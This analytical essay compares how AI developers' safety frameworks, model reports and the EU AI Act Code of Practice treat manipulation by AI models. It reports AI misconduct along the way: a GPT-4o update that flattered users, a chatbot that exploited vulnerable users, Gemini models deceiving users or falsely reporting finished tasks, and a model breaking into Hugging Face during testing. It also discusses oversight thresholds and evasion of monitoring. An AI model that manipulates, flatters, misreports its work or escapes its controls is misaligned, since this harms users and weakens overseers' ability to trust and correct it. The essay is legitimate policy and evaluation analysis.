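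An AI safety researcher who spoke to Fortune anonymously thought the change was reasonable. He argued that terms of service could deal with disinformation and other malicious persuasion, that persuasion is hard to evaluate before a model is released, and that the risk is vaguer than the risk of helping someone build a chemical or biological weapon.

The difficulty of testing is probably the best of these arguments. If nobody can measure whether a model has crossed a threshold, the company has a lot of room to decide that it hasn't. But terms of service work only against users who break them, so they would not have stopped the GPT-4o update, whose users had done nothing wrong.

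The difficulty of testing also doesn't explain why OpenAI left persuasion off its list of research categories, which is partly for risks that can't yet be measured rigorously. Zvi Mowshowitz asked o3, one of OpenAI's own models, to assess the company's reasoning. It called the argument coherent but unconvincing and recommended restoring persuasion at least to the research list. The suggestion is sensible, though a chatbot's opinion carries little weight. The framework would then have required OpenAI to develop its account of the threat, work on better tests and publish summaries where feasible.

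Restoring the category would not guarantee much protection. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a forum post comparing the two versions, welcomes the greater attention to misaligned models inside the company but argues that the framework "isn't much of a commitment", because OpenAI does not specify how sure it must be that its safeguards work.

OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it is rewriting the framework again, after an unreleased model broke into the AI company Hugging Face during testing and another, Astra, seemed to be reaching the critical level for cyberattacks (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*). The company was still applying the 2025 version on 1 September, according to its *Path to Astra*. The posts on its *Safety* news page from 7 October to 9 November include a new Model Spec but no new framework.

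The reasons for the rewrite concern hacking, so there is no particular sign that persuasion will return. In the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI was not monitoring the model that broke in, because it had underestimated what the model could do. Any framework that applies safeguards only above a certain level of ability can fail in this way, including for manipulation, which developers are worse at measuring than hacking.

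### Google's threshold for harmful manipulation

On 22 September 2025, Google DeepMind (2025) announced a new version of its Frontier Safety Framework with a Critical Capability Level (CCL) for harmful manipulation. According to Axios' *Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown* (2025), Google had also developed new tests for it, including studies with people. The framework's current version, 3.1, dates from April 2026.

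Under version 3.1, a model reaches the threshold if, by interacting with people, it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" in high-stakes settings that Google has identified, and if this is reasonably likely to cause additional harm on a severe scale. Google calls the threshold exploratory and warns that it may change substantially.

Several parts of this definition narrow it. "Substantially" seems to exclude effects like the one-point shift that Velez and colleagues estimated for covert steering, even though a shift of that size could decide a close election. Because the definition refers to interactions with the model, it is unclear whether the threshold covers an article that a model writes and a propagandist posts, since the person deceived by the article never talks to the model. An effect also counts only in contexts that Google has identified as high-stakes,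 which would exclude a setting nobody has thought of.

Google's threshold for manipulation is based on the harm a model adds compared with a world without generative AI. This is stricter than a comparison with other chatbots, because a model can still count as adding harm when a competitor's model is equally manipulative. Google's thresholds for weapons and cyberattacks use the same comparison.

The framework gives no number for the threshold, and the choice of number would matter a great deal. Suppose Google decided that a model had to move an extra 10 people in 100. Model B, which moved 12, would reach the threshold. Model A moved only 5, so Google would treat it as acceptable under the framework, even though it used manipulative cues far more often than B.

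### Why the threshold belongs to misuse

Google's framework has two parts, one for misuse and one for misalignment and AI research. Harmful manipulation comes under misuse, which Google defines as "threat actors using critical capabilities of deployed or exfiltrated [stolen] models" to cause harm.

The threshold doesn't mention a threat actor, so a model that could change people's beliefs to a dangerous degree would reach it whether or not anyone intended to misuse the model. Google's tests might therefore reveal an ability that the model later used unprompted. The classification matters more for what Google does next. Its possible safeguards include further safety training, monitoring, suspending accounts, checking users' identities and fixing "jailbreaks", the tricks people use to get around a model's refusals. Safety training and monitoring could help against emergent manipulation. The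 others are aimed at users who misuse the model, but a user whom the model is manipulating may be the victim.

*Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* also introduced a lower kind of threshold, the Tracked Capability Level (TCL), for risks that are significant but not yet severe. A model that reaches a TCL goes through a proportionate assessment and receives safeguards earlier. Google set one TCL for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and another for misalignment, but none for manipulation or cyberattacks. It may add others later.

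A lower level would be especially useful for manipulation, because the evidence so far is mostly of moderate effects on large numbers of people. Google does set an "alert threshold" for each CCL, meant to flag a model that might reach the CCL before the next full assessment. When a model reaches the threshold, Google analyses the risk and prepares a response. But if Google decides that the risk is acceptable and the model is still far from the CCL, the response may simply be to move the threshold.

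If a model reaches the CCL, Google must judge that its safeguards have reduced the risk to an acceptable level before releasing the model. It must also write a safety case, a structured argument that the release is safe enough. This is "required only for external deployment, not internal deployment or further development". Google considers its ordinary controls, such as background checks and access limits, sufficient against misuse by its own staff.

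Google's manipulation threshold does not require safeguards on a model's internal use. This is reasonable for misuse, since an employee can reach fewer potential victims than a propagandist with a public chatbot, but it does not address a model that manipulates the employees themselves. If Google used a highly persuasive model internally to help decide which safety tests to run, the threshold would not require any safeguards on that use.

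Google can also consider whether a similarly capable model is already public with few safeguards, and if so, may conclude that releasing its own adds little risk. For manipulation, this could weaken the threshold considerably, because a comparable public model may often exist. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion*, a small free model became roughly as persuasive as a version of GPT-4o once a second model chose its replies. Google may compare its model with a world without generative AI to decide whether it has reached the threshold, and then with rival chatbots to decide whether to release it.

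### Updates that change behaviour but not ability

Google assesses a new model before its first public release. It assesses a later version only if that version has meaningful new capabilities or performs materially better, and if the improvement could undermine the original case for release. To decide this, Google considers factors such as the model's size and its scores on general benchmarks.

This procedure makes sense for weapons, because a model that has learned no new biology is unlikely to have become more dangerous. It fits manipulation less well. An OpenAI update made GPT-4o flatter its users, and a change like that could occur without any gain on a mathematics or coding test. A similar update at Google might therefore not lead to a new assessment under the framework. Google could still catch it through ordinary product testing, or by monitoring the model after release, which the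 framework also provides for.

### Manipulation by the model itself

Manipulation that nobody requested fits more naturally in the misalignment part of Google's framework. That part's lower threshold covers "stealth and situational awareness". Stealth is a model's ability to get around basic oversight, and situational awareness is its ability to discover and use details of its setting. A model reaches the threshold when it has enough of both that, without further safeguards, Google "cannot rule out the model significantly undermining human control".

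Google then regularly assesses the risk. These assessments may consider the model's tendencies as well as its abilities, and they include high-risk uses inside the company. This part of the framework therefore fills two of the gaps in the manipulation threshold. If the risk is too high, Google adds safeguards, such as monitoring the model's written reasoning.

Some manipulation could fall under the threshold for undermining human control. A model that gave safety staff slanted advice to get them to relax a restriction would be undermining that control. But the threshold depends on stealth and situational awareness, which are different from skill at persuasion. A model might win over its overseers with open, well-written arguments while hiding only its purpose.

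Most of the emergent manipulation that researchers have measured does not threaten anyone's ability to correct a model or switch it off. For example, Williams and colleagues' chatbot harmed vulnerable users by encouraging their harmful urges, because training had rewarded it for doing so. The next table shows where the earlier threat models would probably fall.

| Threat model | Manipulation threshold (misuse) | Stealth and awareness threshold (misalignment) |
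|---|---|---|
| Propaganda and fraud | Yes, if the harm is severe | No |
| Products that manipulate their customers | Probably, if the company intends it and the harm is severe | No |
| Training for approval or engagement | No threat actor | No, unless it weakens human control |
| Agents that deceive third parties | Only if the user intends it | Only if it weakens human control |
| Misaligned models that mislead overseers | No threat actor | Yes |
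| Small influences across a population | Usually no threat actor | No |

Google could reply that the framework covers only severe risks and that its other safety policies deal with the rest. That is a fair defence, because a company can test for flattery without including it in a framework for severe risks. OpenAI took a similar approach when it promised to let problems with a model's personality block a launch. But outsiders find it harder to hold a company to an internal practice than to a published threshold.

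There is also a practical argument for keeping the framework narrow. If it covered every chatbot that flatters people, the staff responsible for catastrophic risks might spend much of their time on minor ones. A lower tracked level for manipulation might avoid this, because Google applies less demanding measures at such levels. That level could reflect how often a model manipulates people in ordinary use and how many people use it, as well as how much the model can change people's minds when instructed to.

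### Other Western developers

Companies revise their frameworks often, so the comparisons below apply to the versions named.

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy has no threshold for manipulation. In version 2.2, which METR's 2025 survey covered, Anthropic acknowledged that highly persuasive models could be risky but considered the ability too poorly understood to include in its commitments. The anonymous researcher defended OpenAI on similar grounds. This reasoning better supports studying persuasion before setting a threshold than leaving persuasion out permanently.

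Version 3.0, from February 2026, covers models with opportunities for high-stakes sabotage. These are models that people rely on heavily, have wide access to sensitive systems and can act covertly towards a goal. This would include a model that misled its overseers as part of such sabotage, much as Google's misalignment threshold would, but not a companion chatbot that made a lonely user more dependent on it.

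The 2025 frameworks from Meta, Microsoft and Amazon set no threshold for manipulation. Meta's Frontier AI Framework covers cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons. Meta first identifies catastrophic outcomes, then the abilities that could produce them. OpenAI based its five criteria partly on Meta's framework. Microsoft's framework, published in February, covers weapons, cyberattacks and advanced autonomy. Amazon's, from the same month, covers weapons, cyberattacks and automated AI research.

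Nothing in Meta's, Microsoft's or Amazon's framework would require the company to delay a model because it was good at manipulating people. The companies can still ban deceptive uses in their terms of service, and their product teams can test for them.

xAI took a different approach in its risk management framework of August 2025, by setting a limit on a tendency. It uses a test called MASK, which first finds out what a model states to be true when nothing is at stake and then puts it under pressure to state something else. xAI's limit for releasing a model was a dishonesty rate below one in two.

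This threshold comes closer than most of the others to testing for emergent manipulation, because it concerns what the model does instead of what it could do. But the limit is so loose that a model could lie in 49% of the test's conversations and still pass. MASK also detects only false statements, so the remark to the bank's customer about her grandchildren's inheritance would not count.

### Chinese frameworks

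None of the twelve policies in METR's survey comes from a Chinese company. Seventeen Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, signed a set of AI safety commitments in December 2024. The commitments include general promises, such as testing models for risks and being more open about them, but no threshold for manipulation. This matters outside China too, because many of the best models that anyone can download are Chinese.

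Shanghai AI Lab, a government-backed research institute, and Concordia AI, an AI safety consultancy, published a more detailed framework in July 2025. It names large-scale persuasion and harmful manipulation as a risk, alongside cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of control.

The framework uses two thresholds. A "yellow line" is an early warning, after which a developer should strengthen its safeguards and control how it releases the model. A "red line" marks an unacceptable risk, and crossing it means suspending development, release or both. The yellow line serves roughly the same purpose as a tracked level for manipulation would at Google.

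In a companion report, the researchers measured how far models could shift the opinions of people and of other models. They also tested for strategic deception, which is more relevant to threats from misaligned models. The main limitation is that the framework is a proposal for developers in general, so Shanghai AI Lab can apply it to its own models but can't make Alibaba or DeepSeek do the same.

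### The frameworks compared

"Covered" in the table means a framework sets a threshold or requires a response. If a framework doesn't cover a behaviour, the company may still address it in its terms of service or ordinary product tests.

| Developer | Version | Names manipulation? | Misuse covered? | Emergent manipulation covered? | Threshold | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1 (2023), since replaced | Yes, as persuasion | Yes | Partly; it counted ability but not tendency | High and critical levels | No release at high; no further development at critical |
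| OpenAI | 2 (2025) | Only to exclude persuasion | No | Only deception linked to other risks | None | None for manipulation |
| Google | 3.1 (2026) | Yes | Yes | Only if it could undermine human control | Critical Capability Level, with no figure | Safeguards and a safety case before public release |
| Anthropic | 3.0 (2026) | No threshold for it | No | Only as part of sabotage | None for manipulation | None for manipulation |
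| Meta | 1.1 (2025) | No | No | No | None | None |
| Microsoft | February 2025 | No | No | No | None | None |
| Amazon | February 2025 | No | No | No | None | None |
| xAI | August 2025 | Indirectly, as dishonesty | No | Partly; it counts lies | Dishonesty below 50% on MASK | The model must pass before release |
| Shanghai AI Lab and Concordia AI | 1.0 (2025) | Yes | Yes | Partly, under loss of control | Yellow and red lines | Stronger safeguards at yellow; suspension at red |

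## What developers report when they test a new model

When a company releases a model, it usually publishes a model card or system card that describes the model and summarises its safety tests. Some companies also publish a longer risk report. In *How Frontier AI Labs Present Safety Claims*, Samadi (2026) argues that these documents have become part of how developers answer to the public for their models, even when the evidence that matters most to a release decision is not public.

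### Google's tests of Gemini 3 Pro

Google tested the efficacy and propensity of Gemini 3 Pro, which it released in November 2025. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) describes an efficacy study of 610 people in the UK, with a design similar to that of Google's larger experiments. Some participants read flashcards, while the others chatted with a model that was instructed to persuade them and could use manipulative techniques.

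On most measures, both Gemini 3 Pro and the older Gemini 2.5 Pro did significantly better than the flashcards. Google found no significant difference between the two models, and the results "did not near alert thresholds". It concluded that Gemini 3 Pro had not reached the Critical Capability Level (CCL) for harmful manipulation.

But the study was too small to show that the two models were equally persuasive. The new model could have been noticeably more persuasive than the last one without the study detecting it. Google reports 421 people in the chatbot condition and 189 in the flashcard condition, but doesn't make clear whether all 421 used one model. If each model had 421 users, the sample-size formula used earlier implies that the study could reliably detect only differences of at least about 10 percentage points between them. If the 421 were split between the two models, the minimum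 would be about 14 points.

The propensity test used simulated users. Gemini 3 Pro used manipulative cues more often than Gemini 2.5 Pro, both when instructed to persuade and when instructed only to help the user reach a decision.

The increase in manipulative cues without any instruction to persuade is the result in Google's report most relevant to emergent manipulation. It had little influence on the verdict because Google relies mainly on efficacy to judge whether a model is near the CCL, which it treats as a threshold for misuse. Google also says its framework focuses on outcome harms, so damage to someone's decision-making does not count by itself. It found no evidence that the extra cues made the model more effective and promised to keep monitoring them.

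Google did not publish the rates. In later research, it found manipulative cues in 1.9% of Gemini 3 Pro's replies in a similar simulation with no goal. That is nearly four times the rate for Gemini 2.5 Pro if the older model's rate was 0.5%, but the difference hardly matters if it was 1.7%.

### What an odds ratio of 3.6 means

Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (2026) reports the manipulation results in one row of a table. The highest odds ratio for belief change, compared with a non-AI baseline, was 3.6, the same as for Gemini 3 Pro and below the alert threshold. The card refers readers to the Gemini 3 Pro report for more detail, so it gives no sample size, topic or confidence interval for the new model.

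Without the share of flashcard readers who changed their views, nobody can convert the odds ratio into a number of people.

| Flashcard readers who change their view | Chatbot users who do so, if the odds ratio is 3.6 | Extra people per 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29% | 19 |
| 35% | 66% | 31 |
| 60% | 84% | 24 |

The match between the two models is also less exact than it looks. The uncertainty of an odds ratio depends on four counts: the people who did and did not change their view in each group. If these are *a*, *b*, *c* and *d*, the standard error of the ratio's logarithm is

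√(1/*a* + 1/*b* + 1/*c* + 1/*d*)

Suppose a study with the same group sizes as the one for Gemini 3 Pro found that 66% of chatbot users and 35% of flashcard readers changed their view. The odds ratio would be 3.6, with a 95% confidence interval of about 2.5 to 5.2. Two models could therefore both score 3.6 even if one was considerably more persuasive.

In Google's larger study, Gemini 3 Pro exceeded 3.6, with an odds ratio of 4.76 for strengthening people's views about an investment. If the alert threshold is between those two figures, the model would pass or fail depending on which experiment Google counted. Google hasn't published a number for the threshold, so outsiders can't tell whether the choice of experiment would change the result.

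When a model stays below the alert threshold, Google assumes that no model will reach the CCL before the next regular test. This is reasonable for an ability that grows steadily, but persuasiveness can increase suddenly. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion*, a change in post-training alone made GPT-4o 3.5 percentage points more persuasive.

### The report on Gemini 4 Argon

Google now publishes much more about manipulation, at least for its leading model. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) devotes 15 pages to the subject, compared with about three in the Gemini 3 Pro report. Eleven of the 15 pages cover the assessment against the CCL, and the report has separate parts on threat models, elicitation and external testing.

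Manipulation still gets less attention than weapons. The section on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons discusses whether the model recognised tests or deliberately underperformed. The section on manipulation has no equivalent heading, although a model that could manipulate its overseers would have a reason to hide that ability. The chapter on misuse safeguards covers attempts to get around the protections against cyberattacks and weapons, but not those against manipulation, so readers can't learn from it how easily a fraudster could get Argon to manipulate someone.

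Google has published shorter accounts of its less prominent releases. Google DeepMind says its safety reports contain the full results and its model cards are summaries. In July 2026 its safety reports page listed only the Gemini 3 Pro report, although its *Model cards* page lists cards for Gemini 3.1 Pro, published in February, and Gemini 3.5 Flash, published in May.

### OpenAI and Anthropic

OpenAI has had no persuasion threshold since April 2025, and its system cards now report on models' tendencies, such as sycophancy, instead. The August 2025 card for GPT-5 reported less sycophancy than in GPT-4o, both on a fixed set of prompts and in a sample of real conversations. OpenAI had also used a sycophancy score as a reward in training. A model trained this way should do well on a similar test, even if it has only learned to avoid the kinds of flattery that the scorer detects. The results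 from real conversations are therefore more useful evidence than those from the fixed prompts.

In October 2025 OpenAI added emotional reliance, meaning unhealthy attachment to the chatbot, to its standard tests for new models. The emotional reliance tests address the GPT-4o failure more directly than the old persuasion category did, because they look for harm to ordinary users who asked for nothing improper. They are not tied to a threshold in the Preparedness Framework. A bad result could still stop a launch, because OpenAI has promised to block launches over problems with a model's behaviour, but the company decides how bad the result has to be.

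Anthropic also concentrates on tendencies. In a system card for one of its Claude models, it draws on staff reports from a pilot, automated monitoring of the model's use inside the company and a review of its training data. It also runs an automated audit that separately assesses cooperation with misuse, misleading users, and other worrying behaviour that the model initiates. Separate assessments are useful because a single average could hide the fact that a model refuses to help fraudsters but misleads honest customers.

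The card compares Claude with other companies' models using Petri, an auditing tool that Anthropic has released publicly. Petri has one model expand a short description of a situation into a longer test of another model. Outsiders can run it too, but their results will depend on the situations they choose and the model that judges the replies. The card also includes Claude's own review of the assessment. This may catch mistakes, but it is not an independent check, since a model that misled users might also mislead the readers of its review.

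No result in the audit automatically stops a release for manipulation, because Anthropic's policy has no threshold for it.

Anthropic also learns about misuse after release. Its September 2026 account of disrupted operations describes misuse of Haiku, Sonnet and Opus. Only one case, the illicit copying of a model's abilities, involved the newer Fable or Mythos models. The newer models' safeguards may work well, but it could equally be that fewer people had access to those models or that cheaper ones were good enough for scams.

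### xAI's test of Grok 4.20

xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026), from April, has a section on harmful manipulation. It names two dangers, large disinformation campaigns and damage to society's ability to tell what is true. To test for them, xAI used MakeMeSay, the codeword game that OpenAI once used, with a small model, Grok 3 Mini, as the opponent and a limit of 15 turns.

xAI reported most of the relevant results for tendencies under a different heading, "loss of control". The table gives both sets, for the version of Grok 4.20 that runs as a single agent.

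| What xAI measured | Grok 4 | Grok 4.1 | Grok 4.20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Games of MakeMeSay won | 13% | – | 8% |
| Lies under pressure (MASK) | 43% | – | 27% |
| Answers changed by a user's misleading hint | 7% | – | 4% |
| Replies that differ substantially with the user's opinion | 36% | – | 35% |
| Validation of a user's delusions | 4% | 8% | 2% |
| Cooperation with misuse that the system prompt encourages | 16% | 20% | 32% |

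xAI reasons that MakeMeSay is a particularly simple test of manipulation, so a model that does badly on it is unlikely to pose a significant risk through advanced persuasion. This would be convincing if success in the game were a first step towards persuading people. But in OpenAI's tests, the model that extracted the most money in MakeMePay did badly at MakeMeSay.

A low score can also reflect refusals. xAI's 8% comes from before it added safeguards, so refusals are a less likely explanation but still possible. The figure is not comparable with OpenAI's, because OpenAI's models played against GPT-4o.

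The last row of the table matters for products that manipulate their own customers. A bank would put its sales goal in the system prompt, and Grok 4.20 was twice as likely as Grok 4 to go along with misuse that a system prompt encouraged. xAI attributes this to better instruction-following, which it suggests may also explain why the model lied less on MASK. If so, better instruction-following can reduce lying on one test while making a model more useful to a company that wants to mislead its customers.

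The 27% on MASK is well below the 50% limit in xAI's August 2025 framework, and Grok 4 would have passed too. xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2025), published that December, still treats deception and sycophancy as tendencies that could worsen a loss of control, and xAI is trying to build more natural tests of them. In the two sycophancy tests, Grok 4.20 gave in to misleading hints less often than Grok 4 but was about as likely to vary its replies with the user's opinion.

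xAI does not state how many conversations its audit included. If there were 100 for each model, the fall in validated delusions from 4% to 2% would be a difference of two conversations. The company also gave outside testers an early version of the model to examine for deception and scheming, but the card contains none of their findings.

Later cards may not allow the same comparison. xAI says its Grok 4.5 card is mainly meant to describe the model's capabilities so that people know where it is most useful.

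### Where outside tests disagree with developers

Google's outside testers gave Gemini 3 Pro about 75,000 prompts on subjects such as radicalisation, extremism and harm to democracy. According to Google, the testers' classifier found a low rate of overtly harmful replies. But three months after the model's release, *Revisiting Frontier LLMs' Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics* (Kowal, Timm and colleagues, 2026) reported that Gemini 3 Pro complied with almost any request for persuasion in the study's test, without any trick to get around its safeguards. OpenAI's GPT and Anthropic's Claude models had almost stopped complying on extreme topics.

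Both findings could be accurate. A classifier might not flag a calm, well-written argument for joining an extremist group as overtly harmful, but Kowal and colleagues' test would count it as an attempt. The outside testers also used a slightly earlier version of the model. Google did not publish the prompts, the classifier or the rate, so outsiders cannot tell which explanation is right.

The result also shows that progress can easily reverse. The improvement that followed Kowal and colleagues' first results in 2025 evidently did not carry over to the next generation of Gemini. A company that tests only how persuasive a model is could miss such a reversal, because the model's persuasive skill need not have changed.

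In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) tested both whether models would promote conspiracy theories and how effectively they did so. They had 3,996 Americans each discuss a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with a model that argued for or against it. Several leading models, with their usual safeguards but with permission to lie, could substantially raise belief as well as lower it. GPT-5.2 almost entirely refused to promote the theories. The models that complied were much less effective at promoting the theories when instructed to give only accurate information.

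People who talked to a model that argued for a conspiracy theory rated the model as more informative and collaborative, and reported more trust in AI, than people whose model argued against one. A developer that relied on these ratings would have preferred the misleading model. A later correction undid the effect on belief.

Google's outside testers also examined behaviour that nobody had requested, and found a "substantial propensity for strategic deception in certain limited circumstances", such as misleading a user or developer about what the model had done. Google DeepMind accepted that this could occasionally affect people who use Gemini as an agent, but considered severe harm very unlikely because the model was poor at avoiding oversight. It had solved one of four stealth challenges and three of eleven on situational awareness. This is a fair argument about the risk of a model taking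 control from humans, but it doesn't address the harm to a customer whose agent falsely reports that a job is finished.

According to Mowshowitz, Gemini 3 got a middling result on SpiralBench, an independent test of sycophancy and encouragement of delusions, perhaps slightly better than Gemini 2.5 Pro's. But Google found that manipulative cues had increased between the two generations. A model can flatter people less while appealing more often to fear or guilt, so a good sycophancy result should not replace a test of manipulation.

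### Gray Swan's public tracker

Gray Swan, a company that tests AI models, runs the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety results with 78 model reports and 17 benchmarks. It lists harmful manipulation as one of four catastrophic risks, alongside chemical weapons, biological weapons and loss of control, and it has separate tests for sycophancy and dark patterns. Gemini 4 Hydrogen, which Google released in November 2026, scored 17.0% for sycophancy and 30.7% for dark patterns.

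Readers can use the tracker to compare models from different companies on the same questions, which the companies' own cards rarely allow. This is especially useful for open-weight models, which anyone can download. Whitehead (2026), in *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*, reports that these models fared worst in the tracker's results for autonomous agents. A downloaded model that manipulates people is also harder to correct, because its developer cannot withdraw the copies.

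Coverage is uneven, with 16 results for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and eight for Gemini 4 Hydrogen. Gray Swan also keeps its test questions private so they don't end up in training data. This stops developers from training a model to pass, but it means outsiders can't judge whether a reply that counts as a dark pattern is really manipulative. Anyone can repeat public tests such as MASK, but developers can train on them.

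### What an outsider could verify

The next table sorts each company's tests by whether someone told the model to manipulate or cooperate with misuse. Google's propensity test appears twice because it included both conditions.

| Developer | Instructed | Not instructed | Tied to a manipulation or honesty threshold | What outsiders can check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | Efficacy with people; manipulative cues when told to persuade | Manipulative cues when told only to help; deception | Efficacy | The method in outline, but not the distance from the threshold |
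| OpenAI | No persuasion test required by its framework | Sycophancy; emotional reliance | None | Behaviour of the released model, but not the company's sample of real conversations |
| Anthropic | Cooperation with misuse | Misleading users; harmful behaviour at the model's own initiative | None | Comparisons that use Petri |
| xAI | MakeMeSay; cooperation with misuse | Sycophancy; delusions; lying under pressure | Lying under pressure | Public tests, although xAI modified MASK |

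Lying under pressure is a borderline case. MASK gives the model a reason to lie, so a lie on this test resembles a guilt trip from a chatbot that was told to sell but not to use guilt.

Developers already publish more about their tests for other risks than about their tests for manipulation. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) records that Anthropic's account of its biological tests includes the test set-up, human and AI baselines, and numerical thresholds for ruling a danger in or out. Google's account of its manipulation tests describes the set-up and a baseline but gives no numerical threshold. Google's reports on its models' ability to do AI research are easier to check, because they use a public set of tasks and give a score relative to human experts.

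Google could make its verdict on manipulation checkable with little extra work by publishing the four counts behind each odds ratio, its alert threshold, and how often the old and new models use manipulative cues without being asked to. Its own researchers published such counts for their nine experiments. An odds ratio would not help a fraudster, though there are good reasons to keep secret some details of a weapons test, and perhaps the most persuasive prompts.

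## What regulators require and how they assess it

Google sets its own threshold for manipulation and decides how much to publish about its results. In the European Union (EU), Google and its competitors must also justify their risk assessments to the AI Office, a regulator within the European Commission.

### A voluntary code for binding duties

The EU's AI Act requires companies that make the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them, reduce their systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft. A systemic risk is a large-scale risk that comes specifically from the abilities of the most advanced models. The Act presumes that a model is among the most capable if its training used more than 10²⁵ calculations. The duties also apply to companies based outside the EU if they offer such a model there.

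Companies must meet these duties whether or not they sign the voluntary Code of Practice. The Code sets out one detailed way to meet them, and a company that doesn't sign has to show the AI Office another adequate way. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues) adds that following the Code is not conclusive evidence of compliance, so a signatory could still be in breach of the Act.

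The Code had 29 signatories in February 2026, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, according to the newsletter *GPAI Signatory Taskforce* (2026). xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, which contains the rules on manipulation. Meta refused to sign.

The duties have applied since August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. According to WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026), the AI Office can now demand documents, get access to a model to evaluate it, require a company to reduce a risk, and fine it up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum is €600 million.

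The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). In October, Euronews described incidents at AI labs as the first test of the new powers (*EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents*, 2026).

The office still depends heavily on what companies tell it. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (Gao, 2026), an article for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, quotes Brando Benifei, who helped steer the Act through the European Parliament. He complained that the EU had learned from a company blog post that OpenAI's models had broken into Hugging Face. Manipulation usually leaves less evidence than a break-in, so the office would probably find it even harder to detect without the company's help.

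### Two readings of "harmful manipulation"

Every signatory must assess four named risks, including harmful manipulation. Samwald and colleagues define it as risks from "enabling the strategic distortion of human behaviour or beliefs". The target must be a large population or people who make high-stakes decisions, and the means can be persuasion, deception or personalised targeting. Unlike Google's threshold, this definition does not require a model to have already changed beliefs "substantially".

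On a narrow reading, the definition covers only misuse. A model "enables" a distortion by helping someone else carry it out, and "strategic" and "targeting" suggest a person with a plan and a chosen audience. The neighbouring definitions give this reading some support. Those for weapons and cyberattacks also start with "enabling", and both mention malicious actors. The definition of loss of control, where the danger comes from the model itself, does not use "enabling".

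But the weapons definition covers enabling "attacks or accidents", and accidents are unintended. The definition of harmful manipulation doesn't mention malicious actors. The Code's glossary defines deception as *model* behaviour that systematically produces false beliefs in others, so a distortion "through deception" can begin with the model, without a propagandist behind it. Signatories have also agreed to interpret the Code in light of its aim of assessing and reducing systemic risks. These points support a broad reading that includes emergent manipulation.

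The word "strategic" is harder to fit into the broad reading. It could fit under the behavioural notion of intent that Franklin and colleagues favour, in which a systematic pattern can be strategic even if nobody planned it. Williams and colleagues' chatbot, which picked out gullible users and treated them differently, would probably qualify. An update that makes a chatbot flatter everybody is less clearly strategic.

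| Case | Narrow reading | Broad reading |
|---|---|---|
| A propagandist uses a model to mislead millions of people | Covered | Covered |
| A company tells its chatbot to manipulate customers | Covered if it reaches enough people | Covered if it reaches enough people |
| A chatbot trained on approval exploits its gullible users | Not covered | Covered if there are enough of them |
| An update makes a chatbot flatter everyone | Not covered | Doubtful |
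| A model slants its advice to the officials who regulate it | Not covered | Covered |
| An agent invents a rival offer to pressure one landlord | Not covered | Not covered |

The number of users matters in the third case. If 2% of a chatbot's users are gullible, a product with 50,000 users exploits 1,000 people, which is not a large population, while one with 500 million users exploits ten million.

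The Code limits the burden of the broad reading by making the depth of an assessment proportionate to the risk. This addresses a company's reasonable worry that it would have to investigate every undesirable behavior of every chatbot. The narrow reading has a worse consequence. A company could find that its model was misleading regulators in its own interest and conclude that this was not harmful manipulation, although the definition specifically mentions high-stakes decision-makers.

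The broad reading therefore seems better to me than the narrow one, but a court has yet to choose between them.

### Other routes into the Code

Manipulation that falls outside the definition may still come under the Code's loss of control category, which covers people losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. The Code lists deception and misalignment among the possible causes. A model that persuaded safety staff to relax a restriction would fit this category, but a companion chatbot that made a lonely user dependent on it would not, because the company could still change the chatbot or switch it off.

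The Code also lists sources of risk that companies should consider. One is a model's tendency to use its abilities in harmful ways, and the Code gives manipulation and deception as examples. This is the Code's clearest reference to propensity. Because the Code lists the tendency only as a source of risk, a company has to consider it when looking for risks but can still conclude that it creates no systemic risk.

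The third route is a duty to look for risks beyond the four named ones. Companies must list these other risks, drawing on examples such as risks to public mental health, democratic processes and economic security. Encouraging delusions could easily count as a risk to public mental health. Companies must also consider what they learn from monitoring and incidents, so a developer could not simply ignore a case like the OpenAI update that made its model flatter users.

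A risk found this way counts only if it is specific to the abilities of the most advanced models. A company could argue that manipulation fails this test because Williams and colleagues produced targeted manipulation in a small model. A regulator could reply that advanced models are better at recognising vulnerable users and keeping their trust. Both arguments are plausible, and better evidence on how emergent manipulation changes with ability would help to decide between them.

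### From scenarios to a decision

A signatory must complete a full assessment before it puts a model on the EU market. It first writes scenarios in which each risk leads to harm, then models the steps from the risk to the harm. The Code requires an "appropriate" number of scenarios but does not specify their content, which affects the rest of the assessment. If every scenario involves a propagandist, the company will probably test whether the model obeys propagandists. Including a scenario in which a chatbot learns from sales figures to frighten customers gives the company a reason to test what its training does to the model.

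The company then evaluates the model's "capabilities, propensities, affordances, and/or effects". Affordances are features of the model's situation, such as its access to tools. Because the list says "and/or", a company could argue that testing capabilities alone is enough. But the evaluations must also include open-ended testing to find unexpected behaviour. This requirement is probably the most likely to uncover manipulation that nobody requested.

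The Code sets two minimum standards for elicitation. Testers must be at least as good at bringing out a model's abilities as the people who might misuse it, and they must test the model under conditions that match how the company expects people to use it. The second standard matters more for emergent manipulation. For example, a model intended for companion apps should be tested in long, personal conversations rather than with a single request to write propaganda.

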